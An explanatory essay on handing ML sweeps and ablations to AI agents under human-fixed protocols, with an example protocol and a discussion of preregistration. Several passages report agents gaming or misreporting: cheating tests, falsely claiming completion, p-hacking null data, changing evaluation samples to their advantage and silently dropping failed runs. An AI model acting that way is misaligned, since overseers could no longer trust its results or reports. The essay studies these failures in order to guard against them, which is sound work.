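# Delegating experimental sweeps and ablations to AI under a protocol fixed by humans

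## What is handed to the AI and what the human keeps

Much of machine-learning research consists of running variations on one experiment. Researchers train a model under many settings to find the best ones, remove parts of it to learn what each contributes, and repeat earlier experiments to see whether the results hold. Increasingly, they hand these runs to AI agents, which are systems built on large language models that write code, launch experiments, read the results and decide what to run next. The human chooses the question, data, metric and rules beforehand and reads the results afterwards. It is still unclear how far anyone can trust the conclusions when the human controlled only the protocol.

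In March 2026, Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, tried autoresearch, a system that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had just built. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that Lütke instructed its AI agent to improve the quality and speed of a model on internal company data and left it running overnight. By morning the agent had run 37 experiments, and Lütke announced a 19% gain in performance. We cannot tell from those two numbers whether the gain would survive a second run, new data, or a close look at what the agent had changed.

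### The vocabulary

Examples for most of the terms come from a larger project. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) had two research agents, one running on Claude Opus and the other on Gemini 2.5 Pro, search for a model that recognises collisions in dashcam video. The agents completed 10,469 experiments in 27 days.

A *protocol* is the written rules of an experiment, fixed before it runs. For a project like Li's, it would specify the 1,500 videos, the score used to choose between models, the computing budget, the changes the agents may make and the analysis that follows. A *hyperparameter* is a setting chosen before training rather than learned by the model. The usual example is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Li's agents could set it anywhere between 0.00001 and 0.01. A small *sweep* would involve training the same model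 at four learning rates in that range and comparing the scores.

An *ablation* removes or replaces one component to measure what it contributes. Li's best model used focal loss, a training objective that gives less weight to easy examples, and scored 0.9245 out of 1; the best model with an ordinary objective scored 0.8763. Li compares the best runs of two groups that may differ in more than the objective, so this is not strictly an ablation. In a *replication*, a second team would train the winning model again to see whether it still scores about 0.92.

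A rerun will rarely reproduce the 0.9245 score exactly. Training starts from a random number, the seed, and this alone can make two runs of identical code differ by a point or so. That spread is called *seed noise*. Researchers therefore need a *validation set* for comparing candidates during the search and a separate *held-out test set* that the search never uses. Li put 10% of the videos into each. The 0.9245 is a validation score, so it comes from the same videos used to pick the winner.

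Such scores run high because of the *winner's curse*, which means that the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good that candidate is. Suppose that none of 37 overnight experiments improved the model, and that seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If the noise is independent and follows a bell curve, the highest of the 37 scores will still be, on average, about 2.1 standard deviations above the model's true score, so the researcher will see an improvement of about 0.6 points that does not exist. Lütke's 19% may be almost entirely real, but the number of experiments is reason enough to check it.

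A *silent deviation* is a departure from the protocol that the agent does not report. For example, the rules call for five seeds, two runs crash, and the agent averages the remaining three without saying so. *Evaluation gaming* means raising the score in a way that does not answer the question, for instance by training on the test videos. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own figures from impossible coding tasks: Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Most sweeps are possible to complete, so these rates do not carry over to them, but they show that models sometimes cheat or misreport their work.

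The *run log* is the full record of the agent's work, including code versions, commands, outputs, failed runs and stated reasoning. Complete logs are hard to keep. Only 1,337 of Li's 10,469 completed experiments had configuration records complete enough for the analysis of components, mostly because the early runs used an older format.

### How much people hand over

Classical automated tuning is at the cautious end of the scale. A person lists the settings and their ranges, and a program tries combinations, either at random or by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores so far to estimate which combinations are likely to do well. The program cannot go outside the list, reinterpret the question or edit the scoring script. Its results are still subject to the winner's curse, because the best of many scores can be partly due to luck.

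Agents that edit code under a fixed evaluation have far more freedom. Kahn recounts that when critics told Karpathy he had rediscovered automated tuning, he answered that the older methods were useless compared with a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. He has a point about power, but an agent that can rewrite the training code can also break the comparison, which makes its results harder to trust. Even in Li's project, where the agents chose from a defined space of 108,000 combinations (plus continuous settings within each), the system repaired crashed runs by asking a language model to patch the code. It tried this 64 times, and 52 of the patches stopped the crash at the first attempt, but this does not show that the patched runs were still the same experiments.

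AI-scientist systems are at the far end of the scale because they also choose the question and write the paper. Mixed cases fall between them and the code-editing agents. In one, Anthropic's agents designed every experiment on a safety problem, while people chose the problem and the scoring rubric. Delegation under a protocol is in the middle of the scale. The agent may write code, schedule runs and draft the analysis, but a human has already fixed the question and the measure.

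The field moved along this scale in about fifteen years. The standard versions of random and Bayesian search, which Li treats as classical, date from 2011 and 2012. Well-known methods for automatically searching over network designs followed in 2018 and 2019. Language-model agents that write and run research code appeared in 2024, among them the AI Scientist of Lu and colleagues, which also wrote up its results. Practice inside the laboratories lagged a little. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff who copied short snippets from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, then worked with agents that edited whole files, and now use agents that run code and pass hours of work to other agents.

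### What the laboratories say they do

The figures for late 2026 come largely from the companies themselves. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI claims to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI adds that its computing power had also grown a great deal.

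OpenAI sorts research work into six phases, following a scheme from the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Agent use grew in every category of research activity between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents produced, and people still chose which ideas and results to pursue. That is close to the division of labour under a protocol, where the human decides and designs while the agent builds, runs and drafts the analysis. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, which is a concern for anyone who plans to leave a run unattended overnight.

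Anthropic published its own measurements on 17 September. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company says that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. On Epoch AI's scale from zero to five, "leads" is level four and means that a person gives a general instruction and keeps watch while the AI does most of the job. A sweep that runs overnight under written rules would probably count as "leads". More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or higher, and none of it was fully autonomous. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) says the percentages come from a sample of about 15,000 tasks, drawn mainly from the company's work records for July. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate evaluator, also Claude, assigned the level.

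Hours are no easier to interpret. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites Anthropic's statement that agent work hours overtook human ones in March 2026, and its finding that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Human attention is also scarce for checking. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and that about 50 reach a person. These monitors check for dangerous conduct, so they would presumably not flag a badly run ablation.

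The most relevant self-reported result comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The goal and metric are fixed in advance. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. This is strong evidence that agents can do the work when the target is clear. But the task is about as favorable as one could pick, because a clock measures the result and a test suite catches most ways to cheat.

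METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that human researchers are in control and use the models mainly as assistants. METR considered informal staff polls, in which employees estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold, very weak evidence, and it warned that the benchmark index covers easily verified tasks and could overstate the real improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration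 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two models and gave everyone the same task, to speed up a fine-tuning script in eight hours of active work. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study compares only the two models, so it does not show how either compares with no AI.

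Nearly all of these numbers measure speed or volume. The success rate on researchers' tasks comes closest to measuring correctness, and at both companies an AI model judges success. Neither company reports what share of agent-run experiments reached correct conclusions.

### Why some safety researchers like the split

Besides speed, another motive for delegating comes from alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, where many expect human researchers alone to be too slow. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe the usual plan, which they then criticise. Under this plan, developers first build agents that can do empirical work such as writing code and running experiments, and confirm that the agents are not secretly pursuing their own aims. They then use those agents to gather evidence about the safety of the next generation, and hand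 over more of the research as confidence grows.

In the early stages of this plan, humans set the targets and agents work towards them. The plan is attractive because it separates crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. In a crisp task, such as writing experiment code to a specification, success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer. Reasonable experts may differ on fuzzy questions, such as what the experiment implies for the safety of a future system. If agents do the crisp work and people keep the fuzzy judgements, each delegated task is bounded, and even someone who does not trust the agent can check it.

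Bowkis and colleagues doubt that work can be divided cleanly between the AI and the human, arguing that even tasks that look crisp contain many judgement calls about details. Their example is automated red teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave, in which an agent must decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read a given transcript and how to present the results. They add that training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The objection is sound, but it is stronger for some tasks than for others. A learning-rate sweep involves perhaps a dozen judgement calls, such as the range, the spacing, the treatment of crashed runs and the length of training, and a careful person can write most of them down beforehand, whereas nobody knows how to write such a list for red teaming.

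Humans may not always be better than AI at the parts of the work they now keep. Anthropic currently reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose. The same essay describes 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour. In 64% of them, a Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's proposed next step to the human's. The company had picked moments where the human choice left room for improvement, which favours the model, but the figure for its best model five months earlier was 51%. If the trend continues, skill will become a weaker reason to leave these choices to humans. Safety will still be a reason, because a person who fixes the question and the measure can check the agent's work against something the agent did not write.

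### Four conditions for a trustworthy conclusion

Whether the arrangement delivers that benefit depends on more than the division of labour. A conclusion from a delegated experiment deserves trust if four things are true:

1. The protocol would reveal the answer if followed.
2. The agent followed it.
3. Nobody, human or agent, chose or reported the results selectively.
4. The conclusion goes no further than what the experiment tested.

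Each can fail while the others hold. Say a researcher asks whether focal loss helps. If the protocol tunes the learning rate for focal loss but leaves the rival objective at its default, the comparison misleads even if the runs are executed perfectly. If the protocol is fair but the code has a bug, the runs test something else. Li fixed four infrastructure bugs over three days, and the curve of best scores jumped with the fixes. By Li's own analysis, most of the searching agents' apparent progress over the whole campaign came from repairs. Reporting can be selective without bad intent, as when a summary shows only the best seed. A conclusion can also overreach after a flawless experiment. In Li's main dataset, one pretrained video model was the best foundation for the detector, but a different one won on a second collision dataset. The main dataset's results therefore supported a claim about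 which model was best for those videos, but not about which was best for detecting collisions in general.

All four must hold, so moderate doubts add up. If a researcher is 90% sure of each and the doubts are independent, they should be only about 66% sure that all four hold.

The human's protocol secures at most the first condition. It can require five seeds, a complete log and a modest conclusion, but the researcher has to check the code, the log and the reruns to know whether the agent complied. Even the first condition is secure only to the extent that the protocol settles the choices that could change the answer. The agent will make any choices the protocol leaves open, and the experiment will then be partly the agent's design.

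## Writing a protocol that leaves little to interpret

Suppose a team has devised a training method with three components, A, B and C, and wants to know whether it makes a small language model safer. With ordinary training, which serves as the baseline, the model scores 60 out of 100 on a safety benchmark. Seed noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. The team can afford to try the method in 40 configurations, which combine five learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and two batch sizes (the number of examples in each training step). It hands the runs to a research agent with these instructions:

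> Test whether our new training method beats the baseline on the safety benchmark. Try up to 40 configurations, use several seeds and fix anything that breaks. Report the best result and whether it is significant.

Someone in the same group could work from a protocol that leaves some details out, because they know how the group treats crashes and baselines and would ask about the rest. An agent will often decide these details itself, and its report may not mention that it made those decisions.

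### How six open choices allow 729 analyses

The instructions leave at least six choices open, and a careful researcher could defend any of three options for each:

| Open choice | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which saved version of the model to score | the last | the best on validation data | an average of the last three |
| Crashed runs | leave them out | rerun with a new seed | score the last saved version |
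| Combining seeds | mean | median | mean without the extremes |
| Baseline settings | the usual ones | the method's best ones | tuned separately |
| Benchmark score | average over prompts | average over topics | worst topic |
| Statistical test | t-test | rank test | resampling |

Six choices with three options each give 3⁶, or 729, ways to analyse the same experiment. If the method does nothing, each analysis still has the usual 5% chance of showing a statistically significant effect. The analyses overlap heavily, so they don't amount to 729 separate chances. But even if they varied only as much as 14 independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result would be 51%.

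Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) named such choices researcher degrees of freedom in *False-Positive Psychology*. They simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect for each scenario. The freedom to choose between two correlated outcome measures raised the rate of false positives from 5% to 9.5%. A researcher who could also add observations after a disappointing test, adjust for gender and drop one of three conditions got a significant result 60.7% of the time. They then used the same kind of freedom in an experiment with real students, and found that those who heard "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than those who heard another song (p = 0.04). They attributed researchers' use of this freedom to ambiguity about the right choice, combined with the wish for a result, rather than to dishonesty.

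Coding agents use the same latitude. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. That request is leading, but "report the best result" is similar. Asking the agent to be careful may not help much. On real survey data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose the same analysis 2.42 times as often when that analysis was significant.

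An agent's results may also depend on what it thinks the team hopes to find. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and reported one. The reported effects leaned towards the assigned belief, even on data that the researchers had shuffled to remove any real link. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports. Fixing the quantity to estimate in advance did not close the gap between agents with opposing beliefs, so a protocol that names only the primary measure would still leave an agent much of its freedom to choose among analyses. A run of 100 models cost about $1.68. At that rate, eight runs would cover 729 analyses of stored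 results for about $13.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reached a milder result than Miao and colleagues did on a similar immigration question. In 20 independent runs of Claude Code and Codex, an assigned anti-immigration belief changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates or final verdicts. The results may differ because Miao and colleagues' agents had to pick one model out of 100 after seeing all the results. Even so, the milder study identifies the step from an estimate to a verdict as the main weakness. It seems prudent to leave the team's hopes out of the instructions and to write down in advance which numbers would count as success.

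### The protocol rewritten

The team could replace its three sentences with eleven lines:

1. Hypothesis: with equal tuning, the full method (A, B and C together) gives a higher mean score than the baseline on the held-out test set.
2. Factors and ranges: learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00003, 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001; weight decay of 0, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1; batch sizes of 32 and 64. Everything else stays as in the attached code.
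3. Data splits: the attached lists divide the benchmark's prompts equally into a validation set and a held-out test set. The agent works only with the validation set. The team scores the final models on the test set.
4. Primary measure: the percentage of safe answers over all prompts, according to the attached scoring script, from the model at the last training step.
5. Seeds: one per configuration in the sweep, then ten new ones, numbered 101 to 110, for the best configuration of the method and the best of the baseline.
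6. Tuning budget: all 40 configurations for the method and the same 40 for the baseline. Validation scores decide the best of each.
7. Stopping rule: stop after 80 sweep runs and 20 final runs. Every run trains for 10,000 steps.
8. Crashed runs: retry once with the same seed and settings. After a second crash, record a failure and keep the run in the table. If a final run fails twice, stop and ask. A run that trains badly but finishes is a result, not a crash.
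9. Analysis: subtract the baseline's mean test score from the method's. Report an improvement if the difference exceeds 0.9 points. Otherwise, report that the experiment did not show one.
10. Permitted repairs: file paths, job scheduling and the number of data-loading processes. Ask before changing anything else.
11. Deviations: log every departure from these lines, with the time, the reason and the runs it affects. Attach the list of all 100 planned runs and what became of each.

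### What each line prevents

If the protocol leaves the hypothesis open, the agent may answer an easier question. For example, it could notice that the method helps only with prompts about weapons and present that as the finding. *FARS* (2026), which describes a fully automated research system, warns of agents that add unrequested experiments, modify the success criteria or declare success on incomplete results.

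When a protocol leaves open which factors to vary, the agent may change several things at once. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten rules for research agents, partly in response to this failure. After one successful change, their agents tended to combine it with the next idea in a single run, so nobody could tell which had helped. When the protocol leaves ranges open, an agent that finds the method's best learning rate at the edge of the range may extend the range for the method but not for the baseline.

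If the protocol doesn't specify the data split, the agent can choose one after seeing the data. In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, Waks and Glocker (2026) write that "nothing is falsified; a decision migrates". Reviewers who see only the finished study may not notice. Waks and Glocker planted one fault in each of eight study packages and showed the packages to 18 AI judges without the approved plans. Between 16 and 18 judges flagged each fault that left a visible contradiction, such as unequal budgets. Only two flagged the missing split, and only one flagged a missing results file. The test was small, Waks and Glocker made the cases themselves, and the judges could abstain. But the pattern makes sense, because reviewers are unlikely to notice that something is missing if nobody told them to expect it.

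A loosely defined measure lets the agent choose how to score results. Zimmer and colleagues caught an agent that had changed the number of evaluation samples to "speed up evaluation", which happened to improve its results and gave it an unfair advantage over the baselines. The choice of scoring software can also change results by more than the effect under study. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of 44 ways to make results look better than they are, describes a model that scored about 30% lower on a standard knowledge test under one evaluation program than under others, because of tiny differences in how the programs formatted the questions.

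If the protocol doesn't specify the number of seeds, the agent can run many and keep the ones with the best scores. Leech and colleagues mention a spurious gain of 1.82% on an image-recognition benchmark from choosing the best of 10,000 seeds. The right number depends on how noisy the scores are. If each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two averages of *n* seeds has a standard deviation of √(2/*n*) points. With ten seeds each, that is 0.45 points, and 1.96 times 0.45 gives the threshold of 0.9 in line 9. If the method really adds 1.5 points, the measured gain will exceed that threshold about nine times in ten. With three seeds, the threshold rises to 1.6, and the measured gain would exceed it less than half the time. This calculation assumes that the method's runs are as noisy as the baseline's, so a more cautious protocol would estimate the noise from the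 20 final runs.

The tuning budget has to cover the baseline as well as the method. If 40 configurations would have lifted the baseline from 60 to 61, then one point of the method's apparent gain does not come from A, B or C. An agent told to improve the method has no particular reason to spend runs on the baseline. People neglect baselines too. According to Leech and colleagues, 79% of papers claiming that machine learning beats standard solvers for certain physics equations compared it with a weak baseline. They concede that a "similar amount" of tuning is hard to define. It is easy here because the method and the baseline share the same three hyperparameters, but if the method had two extra ones, someone would have to decide whether to give both the same number of configurations or the same computing time.

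Without a stopping rule, the agent may add seeds until the result becomes significant. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who started with 10 observations per condition, tested after each additional one, and stopped at 50 if the result was still not significant. This procedure produced a false positive 22% of the time. Agents also stop too early. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) sometimes treated its turn as finished after submitting a job.

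An agent may be tempted to drop crashed runs without reporting them, and crashes are rarely random. If the method makes training unstable and the unstable runs are left out of the average, the method looks better than it is. Waks and Glocker therefore want the expected runs listed before the start. If the plan has 24 runs and 20 succeed, the record must account for all 24, and retries must not increase the total. An agent can also wrongly blame the method for a crash. When one of Zimmer and colleagues' agents ran out of memory, it concluded that the method "doesn't scale". The cause was an unnecessary copy of a large matrix, and without that copy the method clearly beat the baseline.

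If the protocol doesn't fix the analysis, the agent can look for one that gives a more favourable result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports sessions in which an agent recommended removing readings from unfavourable days in A/B tests, where companies compare two versions of a product on live users. Agents sometimes correct their p-values for the number of analyses they tried, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that this does not fix the problem, because the agent also chose which analyses to try after looking at the data.

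Permission to "fix anything that breaks" is probably the riskiest phrase in the first version. Halving the batch size is the natural fix for a memory error and looks like engineering, but as Waks and Glocker point out, batch size can alter how training proceeds, so the repaired run may no longer test the same thing. The protocol has to specify whether such a change counts as an engineering fix or a change to the experiment.

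Finally, an agent with no duty to report deviations may leave them out without breaking any instruction. *FARS* notes that such deviations are hard to detect afterwards because the agent controls both the work and the account of it. Line 11 cannot make the agent honest, but the team can count the runs in the list of 100. Zimmer and colleagues found that agents reliably violate unstated expectations, so the researchers write rules that anyone can verify were followed, such as "Change exactly one variable per experiment" rather than "be rigorous."

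### Preregistration, and what carries over to agents

Psychologists faced with the same freedom turned to preregistration, which *The Creativity-Verification Cycle in Psychological Science* (Wagenmakers, Dutilh and Sarafoglou, 2018) defines as making a detailed analysis plan before collecting or analysing the data. Researchers usually deposit a time-stamped copy in a public registry. In 2011, Simmons and colleagues asked mainly for disclosure, though their six requirements for authors included a stopping rule set in advance. In *False-Positive Citations* (2018), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn put special weight on preregistering the analysis.

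Nosek and colleagues gave the statistical reason in 2018: "Standard tools of statistical inference assume prediction" (quoted in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*). A p-value is valid only if the results did not influence the choice of test. The same article objects that valid inference does not require preregistration, which is true in the sense that an unregistered plan can be just as independent of the data. But when an agent has read the output of every run, outsiders have little evidence other than preregistration that the plan came first.

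Preregistration takes effort. Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) surveyed 355 researchers, 299 of whom had preregistered their own work. Their paper, *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow*, reports mostly positive experiences but also, in the words of its subtitle, "more work". For a delegated sweep, much of that work is necessary anyway, because the agent needs instructions.

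In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), Vaccaro proposed extending preregistration to experiments in which AI agents are the subjects, such as economic games or negotiations. Her template has researchers fix the exact model version, full prompts, sampling settings, exclusion rules and analysis, and report how much piloting they have already done. To show why such experiments need preregistration, she tested whether language models exhibit anchoring, the human tendency to let an initial number pull later estimates towards it. She crossed nine models with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. Results across the 2,430 combinations ranged from reverse anchoring to effects stronger than those typical of people.

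In the team's experiment, the subject is a small model in training and the agent is the experimenter. Some of Vaccaro's items therefore don't apply, such as how to handle refusals or which models to study. Most of her arguments still apply, though not all as strongly.

Horton and colleagues doubted the use of preregistration when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro's main argument, in reply, is that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense no longer limits how many variants people try. Training runs cost more than chat sessions, so her argument applies less to the sweep itself. It applies fully to everything after training, when the agent can rescore and reanalyse 100 stored models for almost nothing.

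Vaccaro's case against relying on open code applies unchanged to sweeps run by an AI, because published code lets others repeat the final analysis but does not reveal the abandoned ones. Her demand that researchers disclose pilots also applies, and the disclosure should include whatever the agent tried in earlier sessions. She also lets researchers register a whole set of variants, provided they report them all, which suits a sweep.

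Two of her points need strengthening. An agent with write access to the code can change the fixed test sets and standard metrics that led her to place ordinary machine-learning benchmarks at lower risk. Her template also asks researchers to attest that data collection has not begun, which relies on their concern for their reputation. An agent has no comparable stake, so the safeguard has to be mechanical. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the command that launches an experiment runs only if the protocol is identical, byte for byte, to the committed version. *SlowLab* (2026) used a similar lock on 167 files, but it did not cover the preregistration documents, whose fingerprints the researchers recorded afterwards.

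Such locks prove that a plan did not change, but someone may have seen the results before locking it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone can immediately and repeatedly run and revise an analysis on a released model, and proposes committing to the analysis before the model that will test it exists. The team's seeds 101 to 110 serve a similar purpose, if nobody has already trained on them.

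### Leaving the agent room to work

An eleven-line protocol may seem likely to make an agent timid, and there is some reason to worry that agents perform worse when people prescribe every step. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* reports that its greedy workflow produced small changes even when larger leaps were available. But in the project's first phase, when the brief was permissive, the agent also mostly proposed tweaks to the configuration. A rule that it must cite a paper or declare the idea its own noticeably shifted the mix of proposals.

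The lines above constrain what counts as evidence but leave the working method almost entirely to the agent. It can run the 80 sweep jobs in any order, write whatever helper scripts it likes, and debug by its own methods. The protocol should include a further rule only where two reasonable ways of doing something could lead to different conclusions. Otherwise, the agent can choose. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) divides decisions in much the same way, with instructions that state the goal, the resources and the rules for the audit.

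The distinction is harder to keep when the agent chooses each configuration based on the last, because earlier results then affect which candidates exist. Waks and Glocker advise teams to "freeze the adaptation policy, not the trajectory". The team would fix the search space, the number of runs and the stopping rule, and let the agent choose configurations within those limits. Zimmer and colleagues give an example of how much freedom an agent can have under such rules. Their agent worked for more than twenty hours on an open question about training algorithms, making one change per experiment among other rules, and documented over 40 experiments. By the agent's own measurements, its best version improved the model's error measure by about 5% over a strong existing algorithm. The result covers one architecture and one dataset, but the rules evidently did not stop the agent from finding an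 improvement.

Some research should not have a confirmatory protocol. Leech and colleagues say evaluation is easier to preregister than designing models, which they call "chaotic", and a team that does not yet have a definite claim to test is still designing. It can let the agent explore, label the results as exploratory, and write the protocol once it has such a claim.

### Amending a protocol

Even a careful protocol will sometimes be wrong. The team should amend it when a line proves impossible to carry out, or when following it would no longer answer the question, for instance because the scoring script has a bug. A disappointing score is not a reason to amend it. Amendments are best written in advance. Vaccaro allows staged designs with explicit conditions, and the team could add a condition to line 2 that extends the range by one value for both sides if the best learning rate for either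 is at the edge of the range.

For surprises, the agent should stop the affected runs and propose a change, and a named person should approve it before work resumes. Waks and Glocker insist that a confirmation in the chat is not approval. The old version stays on file beside the new one. The entry should say what changed and why, which runs had finished, and who had seen which scores, counting the agent as someone. Suppose that after 30 runs the agent discovers that the scoring script counts empty answers as safe:

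> Amendment 1 was made after 30 of 100 runs. The scoring script had counted empty answers as safe and now counts them as unsafe. The agent and one researcher had seen validation scores for all 30 runs, but nobody had seen test scores. Rescore all 30 runs, for both the method and the baseline, and report the old and new scores.

Real projects keep records of this kind. *SlowLab* had preregistered at most two retries, but one branch needed more because of a defect in the software that connected to the model, so the researchers recorded a decision to allow them. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, one part of the experiment kept failing. Before the fifth attempt, the researchers wrote in an append-only log that they would stop trying if it failed again. The fifth attempt failed, and they reported the result as missing.

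The confirmatory experiment ends once anyone has seen the test scores. Suppose the method beats the baseline by 0.7 points, too little to count as an improvement under the protocol. Someone will suggest running ten more seeds, which may be sensible, but the first experiment's report should still say that it did not show an improvement. The extra seeds belong to a second experiment, with its own protocol and a report that mentions the first experiment.

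## Running a sweep and choosing a winner

The team's eleven-line protocol calls for the simplest kind of sweep, a *grid search*. The agent trains one model for each of the 40 combinations of settings, and the highest validation score wins. Because each learning rate appears in eight of the 40 runs, averaging its scores reduces the seed noise to 1/√8, or about 0.35 points. A learning rate that averages two points more than the others over its eight runs is therefore probably better, whereas a single run that beats its neighbours by two points may just have had a lucky seed.

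### Other ways to search

*Random search* draws every setting afresh for each run, so 40 runs test 40 learning rates, compared with only five in the 40-run grid. This helps when one setting matters much more than the others and nobody knows beforehand which one. Bergstra and Bengio argued for random search in 2012, and it is still the usual baseline for more elaborate methods.

*Bayesian optimisation* also learns from the scores so far. After a few initial runs, the program fits a statistical model, known as a surrogate, that predicts the score of any untried configuration and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. A formula called the acquisition function then ranks the candidates. A common choice adds a multiple of the uncertainty σ to the predicted score μ:

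a(x) = μ(x) + √β · σ(x)

Say the surrogate predicts 61 for one configuration, with an uncertainty of 0.5, and 60.5 for another, with an uncertainty of 2. If √β is 1, the totals are 61.5 and 62.5, and the program trains the second configuration because it might score much better than predicted. A small enough β would favour the first, whose prediction is more certain. The program then updates the surrogate with the new score and repeats the cycle.

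Any of these searches can save computing time by stopping weak runs early. For example, all 40 configurations might train for 1,250 steps, the best 20 continue to 2,500, the best ten to 5,000 and the best five to the full 10,000. The sweep then takes 125,000 training steps instead of 400,000. However, early stopping can discard a good run, because a low learning rate often looks poor at first and overtakes the others later. The team's protocol rules out early stopping because it requires every run to train for 10,000 steps. To use it, the team would have to write the cut-off points into the protocol and apply them to the baseline as well.

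A research agent can carry out all of these procedures, or it can run a loop of its own. In that loop, it reads the code and earlier results, makes a change, trains, scores the result, and keeps the change if the score improved or reverts it if not. The loop is greedy, meaning it accepts any improvement, however small, and builds on it. The agent is no longer limited to a fixed list of changes, since it can write a new optimiser as easily as it can halve the learning rate. But a loop that tries one change at a time will miss two changes that help only in combination.

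### Autoresearch

Karpathy's autoresearch, the system Lütke left running overnight, is the best-known loop of this kind. Janakiram MSV, an analyst cited in Fortune (2026), reduced it to three components: one file the agent may modify, one objectively testable metric, and a fixed time limit for each experiment.

*Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, an online course page, describes a repository in which the agent edits only train.py, which contains the model and the training code. The data pipeline and the evaluator are in a read-only file, prepare.py. A text file, program.md, contains the human's instructions for the agent to run the unmodified code first as a baseline and then loop forever: edit train.py, save the version, run it, read the result, record it, and keep the version if it did better.

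Every experiment trains a small language model for 300 seconds on one GPU. The evaluator measures validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text from outside its training data. Lower is better. The measurement covers about 21 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read. The agent completes about 12 experiments an hour and about 100 in a night. The fixed time makes the runs comparable whatever the agent has changed. The result also depends on the hardware, because a faster GPU fits more training into 300 seconds and a different model may score best.

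According to *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, bits per byte fell from 0.9979 to 0.9773 in a session of 89 experiments, and to 0.9697 in a session of 126. The blog Noqta (2026) reports that a longer search of about 700 experiments produced 20 improvements, a success rate of roughly 3%. The agent found these improvements on a 12-layer model, and they carried over to a 24-layer model, where the time needed to match GPT-2 fell by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

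The transfer is better evidence than the falling validation score, because changes that had won only through lucky five-minute runs would not speed up a larger model. The blog VibeCodeHQ claims that all of the roughly 20 changes transferred, but one before-and-after time for the whole bundle cannot show that, since a few of the changes could account for the entire speedup. In a note on measuring how much agents accelerate AI research, METR (2026) lists autoresearch among the anecdotes. It sees more promise in public challenges such as the NanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small language model as fast as possible, because researchers can compare the agents' contributions with human progress over time.

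### Agents against classical tuning

Critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered automated tuning. They could have meant that agents only adjust settings, or that an ordinary tuning program would have found the same improvements.

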